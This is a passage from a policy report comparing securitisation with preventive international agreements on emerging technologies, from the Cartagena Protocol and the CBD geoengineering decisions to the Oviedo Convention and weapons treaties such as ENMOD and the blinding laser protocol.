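A state can prevent harm most easily when experts know how the harm would come about and roughly how likely it is. With a new technology, they often know neither. In Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, they should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle uses the word "threats" for what Corry would call risks, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which kind of politics is involved.

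Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is weaker than some of its supporters and critics suggest. Under it, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage, but they do not have to ban anything. They apply the approach according to their capabilities, so a poor country may do less than a rich one. The declaration is not a treaty, although many environmental treaties contain similar language. In the pulp mills case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the two countries' treaty, but not that Uruguay therefore had to prove its mill safe.

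The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk. A government that bans a new drug to avoid unknown side effects also leaves patients with the disease. This is a serious objection to "better safe than sorry" as a general rule, but it has less force when one outcome is irreversible and avoiding it means giving up little. For instance, the limits that scientists proposed on mirror bacteria would keep most of the expected medical benefit, because they would still allow work on individual mirror molecules. If mirror bacteria themselves were expected to lead to a cure for cancer, the same limits would be much harder to defend.

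### Prevention inside security policy

These legal ideas come mostly from environmental disputes, in which states rarely intend the harm. Weapons are different because somebody means to use them, and a state that gives up a weapon may fear an enemy that keeps it. Two scholars have argued that states can still apply prevention to military technology.

Denise Garcia, a political scientist in the United States, proposed "preventive security governance" in a 2016 article on drones, autonomous weapons and the militarisation of cyberspace. She wants states to write new global norms, based on existing international law, so that each knows what conduct to expect from the others. States would not need to wait for a disaster or a proven violation. Her three examples were at different stages. Several states already had armed drones in 2016, and some had used them for years, so a new rule could only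 have limited an existing practice. Fully autonomous weapons were closer to Collingridge's early stage, when a ban is easier to achieve but nobody can say exactly what it should cover.

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann developed a procedure for choosing such limits. Researchers first assess what a technology could do and how armed forces might use it. They then judge these uses against a set of criteria and look for limits that inspectors could verify and that would not restrict useful civilian work. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Altmann examined how armed forces might use materials and devices engineered at the scale of molecules, most of which did not yet exist.

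Altmann's criteria fall into three groups. Some concern law, including whether a new weapon would undermine existing arms control treaties, violate the laws of war or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Others concern stability, such as whether the weapon would set off an arms race, spread easily to other countries or give a state reason to strike first in a crisis. The rest concern people, the environment and society in peacetime. A tiny surveillance device might meet the legal criteria but fail the peacetime ones, because criminals and police forces could use it on civilians. Among other things, Altmann recommended limits on very small sensors and a moratorium on altering soldiers' bodies without a medical reason.

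Altmann asks what would happen if everyone had a weapon, whereas a general in the threat column of the table would ask what it could do to the enemy. Altmann's limits still need inspectors, because states do not trust one another. His procedure also depends on forecasts, and a defence ministry can always claim that its own secret forecast shows a larger advantage. The procedure is easier to apply to a separate device than to a component that factories and hospitals use in thousands of products.

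### Six questions for comparing measures

Corry's distinction, the law and the proposals for arms control each describe part of the difference between securitisation and prevention by agreement. The following six questions are this report's own arrangement and were not proposed in any of these sources. They apply to particular measures rather than whole technologies, because a government can securitise one aspect of a technology and negotiate about another.

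DNA synthesisers, which assemble DNA from chemicals to match a sequence typed into a computer, provide a test case. Most laboratories order longer pieces of DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the genomes of dangerous microbes and check the customer's identity. A laboratory with its own synthesiser can make DNA without going through these companies or their checks. Biologists have reason to worry about this, since Canadian researchers reported in 2018 that they had reconstructed the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought from a commercial supplier.

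A government could announce that a rival's army might use the machines to make biological weapons, keep its evidence secret, and ban their sale to that country by emergency order. Alternatively, a group of states that includes the rival could agree that every machine must check each sequence against a common list before printing it, and that manufacturers must verify their customers. Each state would enforce these rules on its own companies and laboratories.

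| Question | Emergency export ban | Common screening duty |
|---|---|---|
| Do governments blame an adversary or an activity? | An adversary, the rival's army | An activity, making dangerous DNA without checks |
| Whom do they protect? | The nation | Everyone whom an outbreak could reach |
| Who decides? | One government | All the parties |
| Do they suspend rules or make them? | They suspend ordinary trade rules | They make a new rule |
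| Is the proposer bound too? | No, its own laboratories carry on as before | Yes, on the same terms as the rival |
| Is the danger imminent or still to come? | Imminent, according to the government | Still to come |

Real measures are harder to classify with these questions. If the government used an existing export control law instead of an emergency order, it would suspend nothing, so the answer to the fourth question would change even though the rival would lose just as many machines. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about forty governments that coordinate their controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, lies between the two imagined measures. Its members already require licences to export some advanced DNA synthesisers. They made the rules together and each restricts its own exporters, but the buyers abroad had no part in the decision.

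The screening duty would not be entirely open either. A complete public list of dangerous sequences could help someone make them, so the parties might keep part of it confidential. Countries with large biotechnology industries would probably write most of the list. A rival could reasonably suspect them of including sequences for commercial reasons, and would want its own experts to take part.

The two measures would also protect people from different dangers. An export ban might slow a hostile military programme, at least until the rival bought machines elsewhere or built its own, but it would not stop a careless student or a terrorist at home. Screening could catch both. However, a government that wanted a weapon could remove the checks from machines in its own military laboratory, so a state that feared such a programme might sensibly want both the screening duty and some export controls.

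Whether a rule restricts the state that proposes it is a better sign of that state's approach than the speeches that accompany the measure. Any government can describe a danger as imminent or claim to protect humanity. A restriction on the proposer is usually visible in the text and requires the state to give something up. Even so, a state can agree to give up something it never wanted, so an equal rule may involve unequal sacrifices.

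### Can risk language make emergency powers permanent?

The writers whom Corry criticised had a reason for treating risk as a form of security. Wars end and gang members can be imprisoned, but a government can say that almost any risk still exists. Officials who use a risk to justify exceptional powers may therefore never have to give them up.

The American government's National Security Strategy of September 2002, published before the invasion of Iraq, argued for anticipatory action against grave threats even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. Like Principle 15, it treated the possible harm as so serious that uncertainty was no reason to wait. In 2007 the security scholars Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster argued that the whole war on terror relied on precautionary reasoning. Such reasoning could justify surveillance and detention of people who had done nothing yet.

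This is a strong objection to the claim that precaution is inherently peaceful. Precaution is a rule about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and following it can lead to a treaty or an invasion. The six questions do distinguish the two courses. The 2002 strategy named adversaries, reserved the decision to the United States, and offered no limit on American weapons in return.

Pandemic restrictions are harder to classify. Morsut and Engen cite lockdowns and compulsory masks as examples of riskification, because the authorities explained these serious measures openly and the public regarded them as legitimate. But in 2020 many governments declared states of emergency and suspended freedoms of movement and assembly in response to a danger that had already arrived. They blamed an activity, close contact, and restricted nearly everyone, so the lockdowns resemble prevention on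 some questions and securitisation on others. Openness and public consent are not enough to classify the lockdowns as riskification, since a successful securitisation also depends on an audience that accepts it.

Barquet and colleagues warn that talk of constant, everyday dangers may lead to wider measures for controlling people, and that experts may adopt these measures far from public view. They tested this only in part. They examined how four cities in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway were adapting to climate change, mainly to floods and storms, using planning documents, interviews and a workshop to check the results. In Dordrecht, for example, they analysed 40 documents and interviewed eight policymakers and experts.

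The researchers found that riskification took the politics out of climate adaptation in all four cities. Specialists measured, modelled and monitored, while wider questions about society received less attention. Local attitudes to risk and memories of past disasters produced differences between the cities, but the effect was similar. The researchers also thought that the lack of urgency might hold back bolder plans. These findings support the complaint about rule by experts, but they provide little evidence about emergency powers because flood planning is unlikely to involve mass surveillance.

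A preventive agreement can have the same faults as securitisation. Delegates may negotiate it in technical committees that few voters have heard of, and a ban may outlast the evidence for it. States can reduce these problems by publishing drafts, requiring parliamentary approval and setting dates for scientific review. Somebody has to insist on these safeguards, but they are easier to attach to a written rule than to a secret programme.

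### When apocalyptic language leads to routine policy

Climate change raises a further problem for the distinction, because politicians have described it as a catastrophe while mostly using ordinary policy instruments. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, Methmann and Rothe (2012) found frequent images of apocalypse in how people talked about reducing emissions, adapting to climate change and its consequences for security, but few exceptional measures. Governments had instead adopted piecemeal, technical schemes like those risk managers use.

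Methmann and Rothe deny that this is an accident. They draw on the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, who studied how a group makes its own view of the world seem like common sense. Methmann and Rothe argue that frightening images of the end of the world make the routine management of risk seem necessary and legitimate. They compare this with the Christian clergy, whose everyday guidance of believers depended on images of the Last Judgement. If they are right, threat and risk are parts of one system, and theorists who separate them will misunderstand both.

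Oels (2012) also reports no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures on climate change. She writes that the attempt to securitise it has therefore failed by the Copenhagen School's standards. Methmann and Rothe argue that the same language succeeded in giving the technical schemes their authority. Corry suggests that what people took for securitisation was often riskification. All of them could accept the same list of policies, but they disagree about what the alarming speeches contributed to it.

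Sweden may be a place where risk management grew without apocalyptic speeches, which would make it a test of these interpretations. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), extreme weather in 2005 turned climate adaptation in Swedish discussion from a non-political matter into one of risk. The national strategy of 2018 treated climate change as a risk that the country could control by adapting. The storms may have had the effect that Methmann and Rothe attribute to images of catastrophe. But Swedes also read international news, so the case cannot rule out Methmann and Rothe's explanation.

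Later events in Britain fit the pattern that Methmann and Rothe described. In May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The following month, Parliament amended an existing law through its normal procedure to set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and ministers gained no emergency powers. Although the Commons had used the vocabulary of securitisation, the measure was an ordinary rule that bound the government itself.

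## Which agreements treat new technologies as environmental or ethical risks?

Governments have had to write some rules about new technologies together because pollen and seawater cross borders. Several of these rules cover biology and schemes to alter the climate. The negotiators mostly described the danger as harm to nature or to human dignity, and they rarely spoke of enemies.

### Asking before importing modified organisms

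Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Countries that imported seed feared that the new genes would spread to wild plants, and many had neither biosafety laws nor laboratories to test the seed. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity therefore negotiated a protocol on trade in genetically modified organisms. Talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down in February 1999, largely because six exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, opposed strict controls on grain. Negotiators reached a compromise in Montreal in January 2000, and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety entered into force in September 2003.

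The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers living modified organisms, which are living things with a new combination of genetic material produced through modern biotechnology. Genetically modified maize seed counts, but flour milled from the maize does not because it is no longer alive. The protocol's main procedure, advance informed agreement, applies before the first shipment of an organism that the buyer intends to release into the environment, for instance by planting it.

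Suppose a company wants to sell modified maize seed in a country that has joined the protocol. The exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing, or require the company to do so. The notification describes the plant, the modification, the intended use and any earlier risk assessment. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and say whether the information is complete. It may tell the company that the shipment can go ahead after at least 90 days without further consent. Otherwise the company must wait for a written decision.

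Scientists then assess the risk, and the importing country can make the company do this work or pay for it. Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the authority must approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. Days spent waiting for information the authority has requested do not count towards the 270. The authority must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval and publish its decision on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Missing a deadline does not count as consent. The authority can change its decision when new scientific evidence appears, and the exporter can ask for a review, which the authority must answer within 90 days.

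Article 10 applies the precautionary approach to this one decision. The importing country may refuse the seed to avoid harm to biological diversity even if scientists know too little about how great that harm could be, but it does not have to. A similar clause covers grain that people will eat, feed to animals or process. The exporters won a lighter procedure for this much larger trade. A country that approves such a crop at home must tell the others through the clearing-house within 15 days, and each importer then decides under its own law.

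More than 170 states and the European Union have joined the Cartagena Protocol, including China, India, Brazil and Japan. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, which grow and export many modified crops, have stayed out. They could keep selling to members because the protocol, unlike the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets members trade with non-members. Their exporters still have to obey the importing country's law, and the protocol gave many poorer countries a model for writing such laws.

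Countries took longer to agree on how to assess risks. Lim (2016), in *Biosafety Protocol stalled on risk assessment*, reported for the campaign group Third World Network that work on common guidance stalled at a meeting in Cancún in December 2016. Countries also disagreed about how far the protocol covered newer methods. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP XIII/17* (2016), the parties recorded that the protocol may also apply to living organisms made through synthetic biology. A mirror bacterium might therefore count as a living modified organism. But advance informed agreement does not apply to organisms that a laboratory imports for contained use, and nobody needs it to make an organism within their own country.

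### What the trade ruling showed

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the European Union (EU) to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They complained that the EU had in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops in October 1998, and that six of its member states had banned crops the EU had already approved. The EU asked the WTO panel to take the Cartagena Protocol and the precautionary principle into account.

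The panel ruled against the European Union in 2006. It found that a general halt between June 1999 and August 2003 had unduly delayed approvals, which violated the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. That agreement allows provisional restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The six national bans did not qualify, because the European Union's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops and had not changed their favourable opinions. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether governments could require approval before sale.

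The panel also set the protocol aside because, in its view, it had to take account only of treaties that bind every WTO member, and the three complaining countries were not parties to this one. It declined to say whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. A study group of the International Law Commission criticised this reading because treaties rarely have identical membership, so panels could ignore almost all of them. Another panel might reason differently, but a right under the protocol may not protect an importer against a complaint by an exporter that never joined.

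European countries continued to restrict modified crops after the ruling. In 2015 the European Union let its members restrict cultivation for reasons such as farming policy or land use, so they no longer had to claim new evidence of danger. Many members used this power.

### Four decisions on untested technologies

The protocol lets each importing country decide whether to accept an import. The parties to the biodiversity convention have instead asked all governments, on four occasions, to restrict a type of technology.

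In 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture patented a way to make plants whose seeds would not germinate. Farmers could not have saved such seeds to plant the next year, and opponents named the method Terminator. In Nairobi in May 2000, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field tests until scientific data could justify them, and no commercial use until researchers had also studied the ecological and economic effects. Nobody has sold such seeds. The recommendation may be one reason, but the biotechnology company Monsanto had already responded to protests in 1999 by promising not to use the method. India and Brazil later restricted it by law.

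Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater to feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide and may carry some of it to the deep ocean when they die. In 2007 the American company Planktos planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. The following year, in Bonn, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to ensure that ocean fertilisation did not take place without an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. They exempted small studies in coastal waters, but marine scientists objected that experiments had to take place in the open ocean to answer the main questions. In 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada. Canada belongs to the convention, so the decision was evidently not enough to prevent this.

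In Nagoya in 2010, the parties extended the approach to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, including schemes to reflect sunlight. They said such activities should wait for an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They allowed small studies in a controlled setting, but only if researchers needed specific data and had first assessed the possible effects. The parties only invited governments to consider this as guidance, although C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* described it as a ban.

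In 2010, supporters and critics disagreed about who should control research. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, told C&EN that small groups of scientists from a few countries should not write the rules for everyone. Bart Gordon, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed using the technology but warned against a moratorium on studying it. He argued that if climate change was among the greatest threats to living things, not knowing the options was also a threat. The exception for small studies partly addressed his concern.

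The 2018 decision concerned engineered gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. A few modified mosquitoes could in principle spread a gene through a wild population and stop it from carrying malaria. They could also cross borders, and nobody knows how to recall them. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, the parties recognised that research and analysis must come before anyone considers a release. They called on governments to consider a release only after assessing the risks case by case and putting measures in place to manage them. They also asked governments to seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities where appropriate. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that the parties also called for measures to detect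 and monitor organisms in contained use, in case they escaped.

### Why people call the decisions moratoria

Campaigners and some officials call these decisions de facto moratoria because of their practical effect, although the parties only recommended, requested, invited or called for restraint. Governments are meant to withhold permission until certain conditions are met, and because the parties work by consensus, a few determined governments can stop the others from lifting the request. The decisions carry political weight but create little or no binding obligation, so they are not preventive agreements under a strict definition.

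The term "moratorium" fits the 2008 decision better than the 2018 one. The 2008 decision requires a global system of control, which no country can create alone. A government that wants to release a gene drive could meet the 2018 conditions by itself, with a careful assessment and local consent. Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* reports that participants nonetheless described the aim as a moratorium, and that a campaigner said the decision let communities "step on the brakes". Researchers who work on gene drives see the conditions as a procedure that a responsible project could complete.

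The United States is not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the decisions' call for restraint does not cover it as a member. Other governments can still use the decisions. After the American company Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, the Mexican government cited the convention's moratorium when it announced that it would prohibit such experiments. In the convention's *Climate-related geoengineering*, the parties recalled that precaution and customary law might apply but were an "incomplete basis for global regulation".

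### Decisions since 2024

According to the ETC Group (2024), the parties met in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024 and reaffirmed both earlier decisions on geoengineering by consensus. Going further than in 2010, they also urged each other to carry the decisions out. Pacific island states, led by Fiji, had proposed the summary of reasons that delegates agreed on. These states are among those with the most to lose from climate change and could have framed geoengineering as an emergency rescue, but they asked for precaution.

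The same meeting moved in a more permissive direction on biotechnology. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol welcomed new voluntary guidance on assessing organisms with gene drives case by case, according to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the field. An expert group under the biodiversity convention that looks for upcoming developments in synthetic biology had examined five topics, including artificial intelligence in biology and vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. Third World Network reported that this work would continue on a smaller scale.

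When the parties met in Rome in February 2025, they dealt mainly with money and monitoring and adopted no new limit on a technology. The liveliest argument that year was in the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private conservation groups. In October the members rejected a moratorium on genetic interventions in natural ecosystems. They adopted a policy of judging such projects individually, as News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* (2025) reported. Their vote does not change the convention, but many of the same governments and experts take part in both. National governments can also act on their own. In August 2025 Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes eventually to use gene drives but had released only modified mosquitoes without them.

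The convention's scientific advisers discussed the dispute at their 2026 meeting in Nairobi. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* describes broad support for assessing each case on the evidence, but disagreement over precaution and looking ahead for new technologies. Third World Network (2026) blamed a lack of time for the failure to settle major differences, and accused commercial interests of promoting unverified benefits. Both organisations have a stake in the outcome, but they agree that the dispute was not resolved. Delegates could not agree on the opening verb of their draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), which contains both "adopts" and "takes note".

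In Yerevan that October, the parties adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of living modified organisms. The closing press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announces no new ban or moratorium.

### Turning a request into a treaty rule

The parties to another treaty, the 1996 London Protocol on dumping waste at sea, have tried to make the limit on ocean fertilisation legally binding. In October 2013 they adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering, which they defined as deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes, with the potential for harm. Governments would have to prohibit any technique on an agreed list unless the list allowed permits for it. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, which governments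 could permit only for genuine scientific research, after an assessment set out in the amendment.

Parties can add other techniques to the list as they appear. This is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since negotiators do not have to foresee every invention or start a new treaty for each. However, the amendment does not limit a technique until the parties agree to list it. They have since begun to examine four more, including making seawater more alkaline so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and brightening clouds over the sea. The amendment covers only material that people place in the sea from ships, aircraft or structures at sea, so it would not cover material released through a pipe from the shore.

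The amendment is not in force because two thirds of the protocol's more than fifty parties would have to accept it, and only a handful have, including Britain, Germany and Norway. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Russia has not joined. Governments seem to have felt little urgency once the commercial plans of the 2000s collapsed. For now they rely on a non-binding 2008 resolution, in which the parties agreed to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research.

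### Changes that children would inherit

European governments restricted heritable genome editing on ethical grounds long before anyone could use it. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows doctors to modify a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. The drafters feared that people might produce individuals or groups with chosen characteristics. Researchers developed CRISPR, which made genome editing cheap and fairly precise, only in 2012.

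About thirty countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, including France, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. Britain considered it too strict, partly because it forbids the creation of embryos for research. Germany considered it too lax about research on people who cannot consent. Neither country signed. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia helped to draft it and could have joined, but did not.

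Britain had not joined the convention, so Article 13 did not bind it when Parliament voted in 2015 to let doctors replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a little DNA of their own, with those of a donor. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children after this treatment. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 would have forbidden it, because the treatment is meant to prevent disease, but girls born from it can pass on the donated DNA. Critics of the article cite such cases to argue that it denies families a benefit to avoid a distant danger. Its defenders reply that the children cannot consent, that mistakes would pass to later generations, and that many couples can already avoid an inherited disease by testing embryos. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 in 2021 and did not recommend changing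 it.

### Why states could not agree on a cloning treaty

In February 1997, shortly before the Oviedo Convention opened for signature, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. European governments responded with an additional protocol to the convention, which opened for signature in January 1998 and prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol entered into force in 2001, but only for parties to the convention that also ratified it.

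In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations to ban reproductive cloning, in which a cloned embryo would become a child. Almost every government opposed the practice. But scientists also hoped to clone embryos and take cells from them for research into treatments. The United States, Costa Rica and other countries wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, because research cloning destroys embryos. Britain, China, Belgium and others would accept only a ban on reproductive cloning. Each side preferred no treaty to one on the other's terms. In November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter.

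Governments gave up on a treaty the following year. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase that each side could interpret in its own way. The declaration is not binding, and Britain said it would continue to allow research cloning.

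The talks on a cloning ban failed even though no one had named an enemy. Supporters of a wider ban would not accept a narrow rule against reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone wanted. Ethical language may have made compromise harder, since someone who believes that research cloning kills a human being cannot easily give way on it in return for a concession elsewhere. Countries instead dealt with reproductive cloning in their own laws, which left gaps. The United States, for example, has no federal law against it. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a person.

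### The gene-edited children in China

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells, to protect the children from the virus their father carried. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from infecting his child, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little benefit. The editing also failed to produce the natural CCR5 mutation he was trying to imitate. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

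China was not a party to the Oviedo Convention. Its 2003 guidelines already barred researchers from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but the penalties were weak. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval documents. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, if the circumstances are serious.

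International rules changed less. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and other scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, under which each country would promise not to allow it for a fixed period, but governments did not adopt one. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended standards, research registers and ways to report misconduct, all of which remain voluntary.

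A written ban did not stop He Jiankui, even though China had accepted the principle behind it, and the Oviedo Convention did not apply to him. But almost no scientist defended him, and China punished him under ordinary law for breaking a norm that its own officials had already accepted. Without that shared norm, other laboratories might have competed to do similar experiments.

### Applying the six questions

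| Question | Cartagena Protocol | Biodiversity decisions | London Protocol amendment | Oviedo Convention and cloning protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do governments blame an adversary or an activity? | Importing modified organisms without consent | Using technologies before anyone has assessed them | Altering the sea on purpose | Heritable editing and cloning people |
| Whom or what do they protect? | Nature in the importing country, and human health | Living nature and people who depend on it | The marine environment | Human dignity and future generations |
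| Who decides? | The importing country, case by case | All parties by consensus, then each government | The parties list techniques, and each government issues permits | The parties, through their own laws |
| Do they suspend rules or make them? | Make them | Make requests | Make them, once in force | Make them |
| Is the proposer bound too? | Yes, but the main exporters stayed out | Politically | Yes, once in force | Yes |
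| Is the danger imminent or still to come? | Still to come | Mostly still to come | Still to come | Still to come |

The Cartagena Protocol scores less well on the fifth question than the table suggests. Many of its strongest supporters were developing countries that exported few modified crops, so they gained a right to refuse imports and gave up little. Exporters would have borne most of the burden, which helps to explain why they did not join. Restraint under the Oviedo Convention was more evenly shared, since every party had patients, hospitals and ambitious researchers.

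Genome editing has also been treated as a security threat. In February 2016 James Clapper, the American director of national intelligence, listed it under weapons of mass destruction in his annual assessment of threats to the United States. He warned that countries with different ethical standards might use it to create harmful biological agents. The Oviedo drafters had instead worried about what doctors might do to future patients in their own countries.

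European governments also made it difficult to set Article 13 aside in an emergency. The Oviedo Convention lets states restrict some of its protections for reasons such as public safety or public health, but not for national security. It allows no restrictions on Article 13, and the cloning protocol contains the same safeguard. A government that wanted soldiers with inherited advantages therefore could not rely on the convention's exceptions and would have to withdraw, which it can do with three months' notice.

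## Can a weapons treaty be preventive?

A weapons treaty can be preventive, even though it is part of security policy and the governments that negotiate it often distrust each other and bring generals to the talks. Securitisation depends on how a government treats a danger, and a government can treat a weapon much as it treats modified maize or an edited embryo. Several weapons treaties limit an activity for every party, including the state that proposed the limit, and governments agreed to them before the weapon had spread.

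### Places without certain weapons

In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. When Soviet scientists built a station on the coast that Australia claimed, Australian ministers feared that missiles might follow. The United States and its allies could have responded with bases of their own, but the United States invited the Soviet Union and ten other countries to talks, and the twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. The parties that run the treaty can send observers to any station at any time, and American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964.

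The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them to place such weapons on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by joining both, because missiles may still cross space on their way to a target, and submarines hide missiles better than fixed launchers on the seabed would.

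A rule that is easy for states to follow at first can become harder to follow later. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. Two months later Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on such weapons in orbit, arguing that the resolution should cover all weapons in space.

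### Rain as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft tried to make it rain on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south. The military hoped to lengthen the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. Crews dropped canisters of silver iodide or lead iodide into clouds, where water droplets freeze onto the iodide particles and form ice crystals that grow until they fall, usually melting into rain. The military flew about 2,600 missions and estimated that they had increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in some places, although nobody could know how much rain would have fallen without them.

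The programme, Operation Popeye, had features of a securitised measure, since it was aimed at an enemy and kept secret, even from most of Congress. Journalists exposed it in 1971 and 1972. Senator Claiborne Pell then campaigned for a treaty, and in 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 to urge the government to seek one. The Soviet Union proposed a ban at the United Nations the following year. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

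The Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977. It entered into force in October 1978, when Laos, where much of the cloud seeding had taken place, became the twentieth country to ratify it. The parties promise not to make military or other hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects to destroy, damage or injure another party. The convention covers techniques that change the Earth or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes.

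The negotiators recorded what they meant by "widespread", "long-lasting" and "severe". An effect is widespread if it covers several hundred square kilometres, and long-lasting if it continues for months, or about a season. It is severe if it seriously disrupts or harms human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. Because the convention uses "or", an effect needs to meet only one of these tests. Another 1977 treaty, the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. Damage has to meet all three tests under the protocol, and many governments take "long-term" to mean decades.

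Mexico and other countries objected to the threshold because a treaty that prohibited large effects might appear to permit small ones. An army could still clear the fog from an airfield for one morning. The convention also protects only its parties, and it restricts use but not research or possession. It has no inspectors, so a government that suspects a violation has to complain to the Security Council. It does not cover peaceful uses either. A scheme to cool the climate would not violate it even if the scheme accidentally ruined a neighbour's harvest, which is one reason the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity could later see a gap to fill.

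Operation Popeye would probably have met the threshold, because the crews seeded a large area through whole rainy seasons. But lawyers could argue about whether muddy roads amount to destruction, damage or injury. Lawyers had a similar argument in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Iraq had signed but not ratified the convention, and many lawyers doubted that burning a well manipulates a natural process.

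No party has taken a complaint under the convention to the Security Council. No army is known to have tried to use the weather on the scale of Operation Popeye since, though few have had much reason to, because nobody can control the weather well. Governments agreed the convention in response to one actual use, but before anyone had a weather weapon that worked reliably.

### What the blinding laser protocol prohibits

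Armies first used lasers to measure the distance to a target or to mark it for a guided bomb. A strong enough beam can also burn the retina, and by the 1980s several countries were developing lasers designed to do this. Governments adopted a protocol against such weapons in Vienna in October 1995. They added it to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon.

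Article 1 of the protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It also bars parties from transferring these weapons to anyone. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling and leaves no prospect of recovery. It counts vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes as seriously disabling. A person with 20/200 vision must stand about 20 feet away to see what a healthy eye sees from 200.

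The prohibition is narrow. It does not cover range-finders, target markers, or lasers that attack cameras and gunsights, even if they blind someone incidentally. It protects only unenhanced vision, which excludes a soldier looking through binoculars. Armies may also dazzle people temporarily. When Australia accused a Chinese warship of pointing a laser at one of its patrol aircraft in February 2022, the protocol was of little use in settling the dispute because nobody had gone blind. Parties must take all feasible precautions against blinding people by accident, including training their soldiers. However, they may still develop, make and store the prohibited weapons, and the protocol provides for no inspections.

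### The campaign and the American reversal

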